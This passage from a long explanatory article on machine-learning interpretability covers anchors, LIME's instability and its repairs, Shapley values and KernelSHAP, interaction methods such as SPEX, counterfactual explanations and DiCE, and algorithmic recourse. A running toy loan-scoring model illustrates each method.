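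Anchors achieve high precision by applying to fewer cases. In simulations on three sets of tabular data, the average anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of test cases, depending on the data and the model. Anchors are longest for borderline predictions. For example, when one model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and country. Anchors for different predictions can also conflict on the same case, although Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely.

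The guarantee also covers only the altered cases the program generates. For images, the program kept the anchor's patches and pasted a different picture over the rest. A network still recognised a beagle that was under water or had a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such images are quite unrealistic, so 95% precision on them is little evidence of the anchor's precision on ordinary photographs.

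### Explanations that change

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later researchers often found that its explanations of the same case varied between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites a test in which LIME coloured the patches of an image differently from one run to the next.

The loan model shows the cause. Suppose the applicant with 90 points has P = 1, and LIME draws only four samples in each run. In the first run, P happens to be 1 in the samples where I and A are equal and 0 in the others. In the second run, P is 0 only in the sample where I and A are both 0.

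| | Income | Clean record | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Second run | 40 | 30 | −20 |

The postcode has no effect on the score, but the linear formula has no term for the interaction, so it attributes part of the interaction's effect to whatever inputs happen to vary with it. Both formulas fit their own four samples perfectly, so a fidelity score computed on those samples would be 1 in each run, even though the explanations contradict each other.

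More samples reduce this problem. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, mathematically analysed a version of LIME for tabular data. When the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's true slopes. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends part of this result to any model by showing that the explanation settles on a fixed value with enough samples.

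But that value depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a poor choice of width can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, even for a linear model. If the width is too large, LIME fits one line to the whole model. If it is too small, only samples almost identical to the case affect the fit, and the best fit is a constant. At a width of 0.1, a loan application with one changed feature would have a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so in practice only the unchanged application would affect the fit.

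Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, observed both effects in a model that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Gaudel et al. note that this default comes without justification.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested whether similar cases get similar explanations. Writing e(x) for the explanation of case x, they searched the neighbourhood of each case for the largest value of:

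‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

The stability of an explanation can be measured as the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. LIME's explanations were fairly stable for a linear classifier. For a neural network, they varied considerably between neighbouring points and often disagreed with SHAP's. In another experiment, adding faint noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the network's confidence but greatly changed some explanations. The noise affected all seven methods tested on the digits, and LIME was among the most sensitive because it works with a few large patches.

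Some of this variation may come from LIME's random sampling, since dividing by a very small distance magnifies any difference between runs. Some may also come from the model itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that if a network responds to background noise, a developer looking for faults may want an explanation that includes the noise. They ask for explanations to be more stable when the purpose is to understand the phenomenon the model predicts.

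### Repairs to LIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list almost 50 modified versions of LIME. Those that aim at stability or fidelity change different parts of the procedure:

| Version | Change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Uses real cases from the same cluster instead of random samples | May miss subtle patterns in the model |
| BayLIME | Combines the samples with prior knowledge about the features | Wrong prior knowledge biases the explanation |
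| OptiLIME | Searches for a kernel width that balances stability and fidelity | Needs many runs |
| GLIME | Draws samples directly from the neighbourhood of the case | Still fits a simple surrogate |

The weaknesses are those that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos identify. S-LIME takes a more direct approach and estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.

Recent tests suggest that these changes make LIME more repeatable. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports how closely repeated runs agree on which features matter, with 1 meaning complete agreement. For a neural network on one dataset, ordinary LIME scored 0.79 and S-LIME scored 0.97. US-LIME, which concentrates its samples near the decision boundary, scored 0.91. DLIME and the paper's own method, which borrows real cases from a related dataset, both scored 1 in every test, but DLIME imitated the models less faithfully than the new method. Repeatability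 alone is easy to achieve, since fixing the random numbers in advance would make ordinary LIME return the same explanation every time without making it more accurate.

Improving fidelity usually means using a more flexible surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear formula with a neural decision tree, which uses gradual tests instead of sharp yes-or-no ones. This improved fidelity over the usual surrogates on several tabular datasets but took more computing. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that people also find larger surrogates harder to read.

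It is hard to tell which version is best because many papers compare a new version only with the original LIME, researchers have not agreed on a common set of tests, and Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the versions. The kernel width also remains a matter of judgement. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that choosing a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible when the shape of the model's decision surface is unknown, and that optimising it requires many computationally demanding runs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists variation between runs and the choice of width among LIME's limitations. It adds that LIME has difficulty identifying the locally important features of a model that follows different formulas in different regions, which is the kind of case that local explanations are meant for.

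## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

LIME's explanation of a loan score depends on a kernel width that someone has to choose. Shapley values replace that choice with a fixed rule. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, and proved that only one division meets a short list of conditions. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff, which gives an attribution with one number per feature.

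### Shapley's formula and conditions

The calculation starts from a baseline case, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. Since the change can depend on the order of the switches, a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

Take the applicant with a high income, a clean record and P = 1, who scores 90. With all three features at 0, the score is 40. The postcode never changes the score, so only the order of the other two matters:

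| Order | Income adds | Clean record adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before clean record | 20 (40 to 60) | 30 (60 to 90) | 0 |
| Clean record before income | 40 (50 to 90) | 10 (40 to 50) | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The shares add up to 50, which is the difference between 90 and 40. In general, the share of feature i among n features is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

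The sum runs over every group S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley's conditions, usually called axioms, are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
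- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two smaller payoffs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those.

Together, these axioms allow only one way to divide the loan score. The applicant's score above the baseline is 20·I + 10·A + 20·I·A, and additivity allows each term to be divided separately. The dummy axiom gives the first 20 points to income and the next 10 to the clean record. The last 20 points appear only when both features are present, so symmetry gives each feature 10.

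Without the symmetry axiom, other divisions would qualify. For example, always adding income first would give 20 points to income and 30 to the clean record, and would satisfy the other three axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that dropping the dummy or additivity axiom also allows other divisions.

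### From payoffs to predictions

Some early methods trained a new model for every combination of features, which is impractical when there are many features. Carrillo and colleagues credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with a 2010 sampling method for classifiers. That method keeps the existing model and fills in the missing features with values from the data.

The idea became popular with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction with a formula of the same form:

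g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ · z′ᵢ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee then set out three requirements. Local accuracy means that the formula must give exactly the model's output for the case it explains. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no share. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its share must not fall. They argued that only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

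LIME's usual weights don't guarantee this. With an unlimited kernel width, its formula predicts 85 for the applicant who scored 90.

Lundberg and Lee said that their three requirements made symmetry redundant, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gave a counterexample. Adding the features in one fixed order, as in the "income first" division of the loan score, also meets the three requirements. The argument holds once symmetry is restored as a requirement.

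### What it means to remove a feature

Most models need a value for every input, so a tool can't leave one out. It has to substitute something, and each input's share of the prediction depends on what the tool substitutes.

The substitutes can come from a single baseline case. The all-zero baseline is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that it can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. If the lender's form had recorded arrears as 1 and a clean record as 0, the all-zero applicant would have a clean record and a score of 50. Income would then get all 40 points of the difference and the clean record none.

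An analyst can also choose a baseline to suit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a refused applicant with a baseline that has the same age and other unchangeable features, so that only features within the applicant's control receive shares.

The other main option is to compare the prediction with the model's average output, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers more intuitive than a single reference case. The tool then averages over many possible values of the missing features. It can draw them in two ways:

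- Independent removal draws the missing features from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are.
- Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the known features.

The two agree when the features are independent. Now suppose that P always equals I, because everyone with a high income lives in the same area, while I and A are still independent fair coins. The average score is 60, so there are 30 points to divide for the applicant with 90. The average output for each set of known features is:

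| Known features | Independent removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Income | 75 | 75 |
| Postcode | 60 | 75 |
| Clean record | 70 | 70 |
| Income and postcode | 75 | 75 |
| Income and clean record | 90 | 90 |
| Postcode and clean record | 70 | 90 |
| All three | 90 | 90 |

Putting these values into Shapley's formula gives:

| | Income | Clean record | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
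| Independent removal | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 8.33 | 13.33 | 8.33 |

Under conditional removal, the postcode gets as much credit as income, even though the lender's formula doesn't use the postcode. It gets this credit because income can be inferred from it.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a third common method, which follows cause and effect. If a high income leads people to move to the area, fixing an applicant's income would also fix the postcode, but not the other way around. The method requires knowing the causes, which the data alone rarely reveal.

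### The dispute over independent and conditional removal

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. That is hard to compute, so their model-agnostic methods approximated it with independent removal. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that independent removal, which had been treated as an approximation, was the correct definition, and that conditional removal was wrong. They considered the model f = x₁, with a second input that always equals the first. When both inputs are 1, conditional removal gives the unused input a share of ¼, while independent removal gives it 0. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the function v, not to the model. Under conditional removal, v changes when the second input becomes known, even though f doesn't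 use that input.

Their argument for independent removal is causal. A person's real income and postcode may be linked in complicated ways, but the numbers typed into the program are the only causes of its output. To find the effect of one number, an investigator should set it by hand and let the others vary as usual, which is what independent removal does.

Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated the problem on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model predicted the disease's progression from only three of the ten available features, but conditional removal still gave shares to the other seven. They warn that a fairness auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores.

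They also found that conditional removal fails when data are sparse. If no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, one value is enough to identify a patient. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets the whole difference, so all the features get equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Averaging over similar patients reduces the problem, but the shares then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

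Sundararajan and Najmi argued that the variety of possible methods makes the claim of a unique solution "meaningless". Shapley's theorem gives one division for each function v, but it doesn't determine which function to use. They proposed using a single baseline case, which the user still has to choose, and proved that the resulting shares are the only ones that meet a longer list of axioms about the model itself.

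There is also a case for crediting unused features. Kumar and colleagues describe the view that a feature matters if it carries information the model uses, even indirectly. Crediting such features can help expose redlining, in which a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. An auditor may want to know whether race predicts a model's decisions even if race is not one of its inputs.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a "catch-22". Conditional removal requires a model of how every group of features depends on every other, and adding a redundant feature changes the shares this method assigns. If the loan explanation leaves out the postcode, income gets 17.5 points and the clean record gets 12.5. If it includes the postcode, income and postcode together get 16.67 and the clean record gets 13.33, even though the scores are the same and the postcode adds no information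 beyond income.

Independent removal has the same extrapolation problem as permutation importance. It tests the loan model on people who don't exist, such as those with a high income and a postcode that doesn't match it. Dishonest developers can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the unrealistic cases KernelSHAP creates, so that its explanations make the models look fair.

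A rival lender that uses the postcode in place of income, with the formula 40 + 20·P + 10·A + 20·P·A, gives every real applicant the same score as the first lender. Independent removal distinguishes the two lenders, because it gives the rival's 17.5 points to the postcode and none to income. Conditional removal gives identical shares for both. Independent removal is therefore better for finding out which inputs a program uses, provided that nobody has rigged the program. Conditional removal is better for finding out which facts about people predict their scores. Readers can't tell from the name "Shapley value" alone which of these an explanation reports.

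### Sampling and KernelSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of every group of features. A model with n features has 2ⁿ groups, so each extra feature doubles the number of values to compute, and each value may be an average over many runs of the model.

The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. In the loan example with the all-zero baseline, each order credits income with either 20 or 40 points. After 100 random orders, the average is typically off by about 1 point, and reducing the error to 0.1 points would take about 10,000 orders.

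KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the shares at once. It uses LIME's weighted regression but replaces the adjustable kernel with fixed weights. For M features, a sample with s features present has the weight:

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when no features or all of them are present, which forces the formula to match both the baseline and the actual prediction. For the loan model without the postcode, this fixes φ₀ at 40 and makes the two shares add up to 50. The other two samples have equal weight, so the regression minimises:

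(60 − 40 − φ_I)² + (50 − 40 − φ_A)²

The solution is 30 for income and 20 for the clean record, the same as averaging over orders.

The weights are highest for very small and very large groups, which show most clearly how the prediction changes when a single feature is added on its own or removed from a nearly complete group. With 15 features, a sample with only one feature present, or only one absent, has 1,716 times the weight of a sample with seven present.

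Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders of the features did to reach similar accuracy. With M features, the full regression still takes time that grows with 2ᴹ + M³, so when M is large the program has to use a sample of the groups of features. Using more samples brings the result closer to the exact Shapley values, but it doesn't help us choose which kind of removal to use or tell whether Shapley values are the right measure.

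### Large shares for irrelevant features

In three papers from 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They compared Shapley values with a logical test of whether a feature is relevant to a decision. Some sets of feature values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. Such a set is irreducible if dropping any member removes the guarantee. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one irreducible set.

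This example explains only the decision for the loan applicant with a high income and arrears, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Arrears alone guarantee refusal, so this applicant's income is irrelevant. If high income and arrears are independent and each has a 50% probability, the average approval rate is 25%. The Shapley values are then +12.5 percentage points for income and −37.5 for arrears. An irrelevant feature therefore gets a nonzero Shapley value, although the relevant feature's value is larger in magnitude.

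It can also get the largest share. Suppose another lender refuses everyone with a low income, refuses everyone who shows all three of its warning signs, and approves everyone else. Each of the four features is an independent fair coin. An applicant with a high income and all three warning signs is refused, and a different income would change nothing. The average approval rate is 43.75%, and the shares are:

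| Feature | Relevant to the refusal? | Share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | No | +26.6 |
| Each of the three warning signs | Yes | −23.4 |

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree with the same pattern, in which one irrelevant feature has a larger absolute share than any of three relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can get a share of exactly zero when its effects in different orders cancel out. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no variables, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger share than a relevant one.

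One reply is that income's share is positive, so nobody should read it as a reason for refusal. *Explainability is NOT a Game* calls this argument flawed because the irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the decision.

A better reply is that Shapley values are for a different question, which Janzing and colleagues describe as why an output differs from the average. Income's share is then reasonable, because knowing only that someone has a high income raises the chance of approval from 43.75% to 87.5%. Income counted in this applicant's favour but was not enough for approval. This justifies the calculation, but not using it to tell applicants why they were refused, because someone who ranked the features by the size of their shares would look first at income, which made no difference to the decision.

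The proofs show that such cases exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to future research how often they occur in models that people use.

### Interactions in long texts

Even when the shares are appropriate, one number per feature can't show which features work together. LIME's weights for "not bad" have the same limitation. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the similar example of "never fails" in *SPEX* and argue for scoring combinations of inputs as well.

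The difficulty is the number of combinations. A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five words. Earlier methods that examined every group up to a given size could handle only about 20 inputs, but SPEX can handle about 1,000. It relies on the observation that a language model's output usually depends on only a few of the possible combinations.

SPEX masks many different selections of words and records the model's output each time. It then writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of inputs, in what mathematicians call a Fourier transform. For the loan model, the sum is:

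f = 60 − 15·(−1)ᴵ − 10·(−1)ᴬ + 5·(−1)ᴵ⁺ᴬ

The three features form eight groups, including the empty one, but the four that contain the postcode have coefficients of zero. Shapley values follow directly from the coefficients. For example, income's share with the all-zero baseline is −2 × −15 = 30. Unlike the Shapley values, the sum also keeps the interaction separate. Multiplying the interaction's coefficient of 5 by 4 gives the 20 points in the original formula.

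SPEX uses an error-correcting code to find the few large coefficients without trying every group. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. SPEX chooses the masks so that each large coefficient is likely to stand out from the others. Related sets of masks then flip the coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies the inputs involved, and the code tolerates some errors in the pattern.

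Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. They measured faithfulness as R² on 10,000 randomly masked copies of each text. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each input a single number. In one example with 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX rated most important was the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

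They also used SPEX to investigate why GPT-4o mini failed a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP showed that both uses of the word "trolley" pushed it towards the mistake. SPEX found that those two words had a negative effect in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

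SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs of the model for each explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of inputs matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In two tasks, removing one input from a group with one of the strongest interactions left a group that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX therefore fits them as a surrogate to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the fitted trees.

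Butler and colleagues tested it on these inputs:

| Task | Model | Inputs per case |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | DistilBERT | 256 to 512 words |
| Questions across several articles (HotpotQA) | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 to 128 sentences |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP) | Llama 3 8B | 256 to 512 words |
| Matching pictures with captions | CLIP | 60 to 85 image patches and words |

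ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear formula with one number per input. About 200 coefficients were enough for the reviews and the pictures. It still used roughly 9,000 to 37,000 masked copies of a 512-word text, depending on the setting. The language models were also small.

Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP's R² is below 0 at this scale, which is worse than always guessing the average. This is partly because of what R² measures. Even for the loan model, the Shapley formula 40 + 30·I + 20·A has an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.93 for the best linear surrogate. The Shapley formula matches the baseline and the applicant's score exactly but has larger errors between them, where most randomly masked texts lie.

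*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor called ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but calculates interactions from them much faster, making deeper trees practical. Across 54 datasets, it generally estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP, often by orders of magnitude, and worked with more than 1,000 features.

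ProxySHAP can also correct for differences between the trees and the original model by estimating the interactions in the leftover error. The correction adds random error, which grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of samples should be far above nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For groups of up to three among 1,000 features, that means far more than a million samples. When they explained how CLIP matches pictures with captions, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result. They also note that many of the tabular tests may favour ProxySHAP because the models being explained were boosted trees too, though it kept its advantage on other kinds of models.

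Faster and more accurate estimates do not make interactions easier to understand. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) graded SPEX, which Yu helped develop, on five levels of evidence. They rated it "partial" on three and "unaddressed" on the other two, which concern whether different users understand its output in the same way and whether it leads to actions that work in practice. Researchers still find complex combinations of words hard to interpret, and the human annotations used to check SPEX on HotpotQA mark the important sentences but not how they work together.

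## Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision

Attributions and interaction scores describe how a prediction came about, but a refused applicant may care more about what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving one with every automated decision about a person, favourable or not. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. They hoped these explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

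Counterfactuals and attributions can point to different features. In the example of the applicant with three warning signs, income got the largest Shapley value although it made no difference to the refusal. Removing any one warning sign would have led to approval, so there are three equally small counterfactuals, and none involves changing income.

### Trading distance against the outcome

The search looks for an altered case x′ that is close to the original case x and gets a chosen output y′. Wachter and colleagues minimise:

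λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far the altered case is from the original. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the target relative to staying close to the original. The program starts with a small λ and increases it until the output is close enough to y′.

For the loan model, let d be the number of changed answers on the form and let the target be 90, the only score that brings approval. The applicant with a high income and arrears scores 60. Leaving the form alone costs 900·λ, and clearing the arrears costs 1, so once λ exceeds 1/900 the search returns "no arrears". The applicant with a low income and arrears scores 40, and the best answer changes twice as λ grows:

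| λ | Best altered application | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/1,600 | No change | 40 | refusal |
| 1/1,600 to 1/900 | High income, arrears | 60 | refusal |
| Above 1/900 | High income, no arrears | 90 | approval |

This applicant needs both changes, and a search that stopped too early would recommend a higher income that still led to a refusal.

The choice of target y′ also matters. If it were the pass mark of 70, the search would never select clearing the arrears for the applicant with 60 points, because the resulting score of 90 is further from 70 than 60 is. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) avoids this with a penalty that falls to zero once the output is safely on the right side of the threshold. This penalty also avoids favouring needlessly large changes.

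With numerical features, the choice of distance matters more. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of employment on a comparable scale. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones also keeps the number of changed features down. One change of 2 units and two changes of 1 unit have the same total absolute difference, but the squared total is twice as large for the single change, so minimising it spreads small changes over many features.

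### Searching with queries alone

Wachter and colleagues ran the search with ADAM, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. ADAM follows the slope of the model's output, so it needs more than the ability to query the model. Because a search that only moves downhill can get stuck, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

A user who can only submit inputs has to search by trial. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* lists three ways to do this, all available in the software that Mothilal and colleagues released:

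- Random search tries altered versions of the case.
- Genetic search repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates found so far.
- KD-tree search looks up nearby cases with the desired outcome in the training data, using an index that makes the lookup fast.

The third way also requires a copy of the data. With many features, a search by trial can miss a smaller change. But the change it reports does alter the output, because the tool has run the model on the changed input. Mothilal and colleagues count this as an advantage over LIME, whose linear formula only approximates the model.

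A true counterfactual can omit factors that affect the decision. "No arrears" is the full answer for the applicant with 60 points, but it doesn't reveal that income also counts. Wachter and colleagues apply this to discrimination, noting that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

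### Cases that could exist and changes people can make

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average prediction. When they measured change by plain squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data record only as 0 (white) or 1 (Black). When they allowed only those two values, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.

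After the switch to the scaled absolute distance, the counterfactuals left grades unchanged. One read, in effect, "if your exam score were 33.5 and you were white, you would have an average prediction." The counterfactuals changed race for both Black students but for none of the three white students. Nobody can follow advice to change their race, but these results show the network's racial bias.

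Counterfactual explanations are harder to apply to images because tiny alterations can change a network's output without producing anything that resembles a real photograph. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals unreliable for images until researchers could better describe what real images are like. For tables of data, using real cases as the counterfactuals avoids this problem, but the changes are larger if no similar person got the desired outcome.

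Even a possible case may be out of reach for the person concerned. Mothilal and colleagues let users fix some features and set limits on others, such as a maximum income. They also filter out combinations that break known causal rules, such as gaining a higher degree while getting younger. Without such limits, their method produced a case in which one person in US census data would be predicted to have a high income after getting married, finishing professional school and working longer hours. Marriage probably appeared because married people in the data earn more.

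### Several options from DiCE

Even a realistic suggestion may not suit the person who receives it. Mothilal and colleagues therefore generate a set of k counterfactuals together. Their method, DiCE, minimises:

(1/k) · Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) · Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first part penalises options that don't reach the desired outcome, and the second penalises distance from the original case. The third rewards diversity. K is a table with the entry 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)) for each pair of options, and its determinant is larger when the options differ more. For two options a distance d apart, it equals:

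1 − 1/(1 + d)²

Two identical options score 0, and two options that differ by 1 score 0.75.

DiCE can suggest unnecessary changes. The loan model approves only people with a high income and no arrears, so two different options for the applicant with 60 points can differ only in the postcode. DiCE would offer "clear the arrears" and "clear the arrears and move house", although the move wouldn't affect the decision. Its clean-up step undoes unnecessary changes only to continuous features, such as income in pounds, so a yes-or-no postcode would stay changed unless the user had fixed it in advance.

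Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about incomes, loans, credit risk and reoffending. When they asked for up to ten options per person, nearly all of DiCE's options were distinct and reached the desired outcome. Methods without a diversity term produced more duplicates and failures as the number of options grew. On the loan data, the numerical features varied up to eleven times as much in DiCE's options as in those from the other methods. The trade-off was that DiCE's options were further from the original case.

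Mothilal and colleagues estimated what a person could learn from the counterfactuals by using a stand-in that gives each new case the outcome of the most similar example it has seen. With the original case and at most ten counterfactuals, the stand-in predicted the model's decisions on similar cases about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. This test measures how much information the examples contain, but not whether anyone can act on them. The researchers left experiments with people to later work.

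### Acting on the advice

Algorithmic recourse is advice to people who receive an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual assumes that everything except the recommended change stays the same, so it makes poor advice if that change has side effects. According to the counterfactual, the applicant with 40 points needs both a high income and a clean record. But if a better-paid job would allow the applicant to pay off the arrears, getting that job is enough. A new job would also reset the time spent with the current employer, and the score might fall if the lender's model used that feature.

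A change can also get an applicant approved without making them more likely to repay. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that a feature can affect the prediction without affecting the outcome the model predicts. An applicant who clears the arrears with money borrowed from a relative gains 30 points but still owes the money. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes recommending such an action as advising people to fool the predictor, and proposes advice that must improve the real outcome.

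König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three kinds of advice. Each looks for the least costly option that meets a different condition:

| Kind of advice | Condition |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The model accepts the altered case |
| Causal recourse | The model probably accepts the person after the action and its side effects |
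| Improvement-focused recourse | The person probably becomes qualified after the action |

Causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse both require knowledge of what causes what. Wachter and colleagues chose not to rely on such knowledge because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to the public. They also had in mind people checking their files for mistakes. Someone whose file wrongly lists arrears needs to know that the arrears affected the decision, which doesn't require a causal model. Their argument is much weaker when the explanation serves as advice, since people may spend money or years of effort following it.

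An applicant may still prefer the easiest change that would get them approved, even if it doesn't improve their ability to repay. This works for one person while the model stays the same, but it may not work when many people do it.

### Advice that stops working

The advice can stop working when a lender retrains its model. König and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retraining on data from another time or place made advice invalid, and others in which retraining on the same data did. They themselves study advice that stops working because people follow it. In their example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that rewards a master's degree and frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches skills, but free tools can generate daily activity automatically. If many applicants use these tools, the activity stops being a sign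 of skill, and a retrained model ignores it. Applicants who followed the advice then get rejected again.

The same can happen to the lender. Suppose each score is the percentage of such applicants who repay. Out of 400 people with a high income, 100 have a clean record and 90% of them repay, while 300 have arrears and 60% of them repay. All 300 clear their arrears with borrowed money, which doesn't change how many repay. The form now looks the same for all 400, and 270 of them repay:

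(90 + 180) / 400 = 67.5%

A model retrained on these results gives everyone in the group 67.5 points, below the pass mark of 70, so the lender refuses all 400, including the 100 who always had a clean record. If clearing the arrears had raised repayment to 90%, the score would have stayed at 90 and the advice would have remained good.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best retrained model also accepts people who follow the advice and whom the old model would then accept, however much of the new data comes from people who followed it. They prove that advice can fail this test when it tells people to change a feature that is only an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. It can also fail when such a feature only influences which advice a person gets. In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often became invalid, while improvement-focused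 recourse stayed valid in a wide range of simulated settings. They recommend advising people to change only the causes of the outcome.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, suggest that the lender should also design the model with people's reactions in mind. They study a linear score with weights w and show that the best action for an applicant is:

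a = (κ/2) · C⁻¹ · G · w

C contains the costs of changing each feature, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The formula omits the action's effect on repayment, so if opening dummy credit cards raises the score at low cost, the formula gives that as the action to take. The lender can prevent this only by changing the weights.

Avasarala and colleagues therefore fit the weights, calculate how applicants would respond, refit the weights to the changed applicants, and repeat. They prove that the weights converge if κ is small enough. In tests on credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to game the score. But the model is very simplified, since it assumes that the lender knows the causal links and its formula produces the same advice for every applicant.

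### What European law requires

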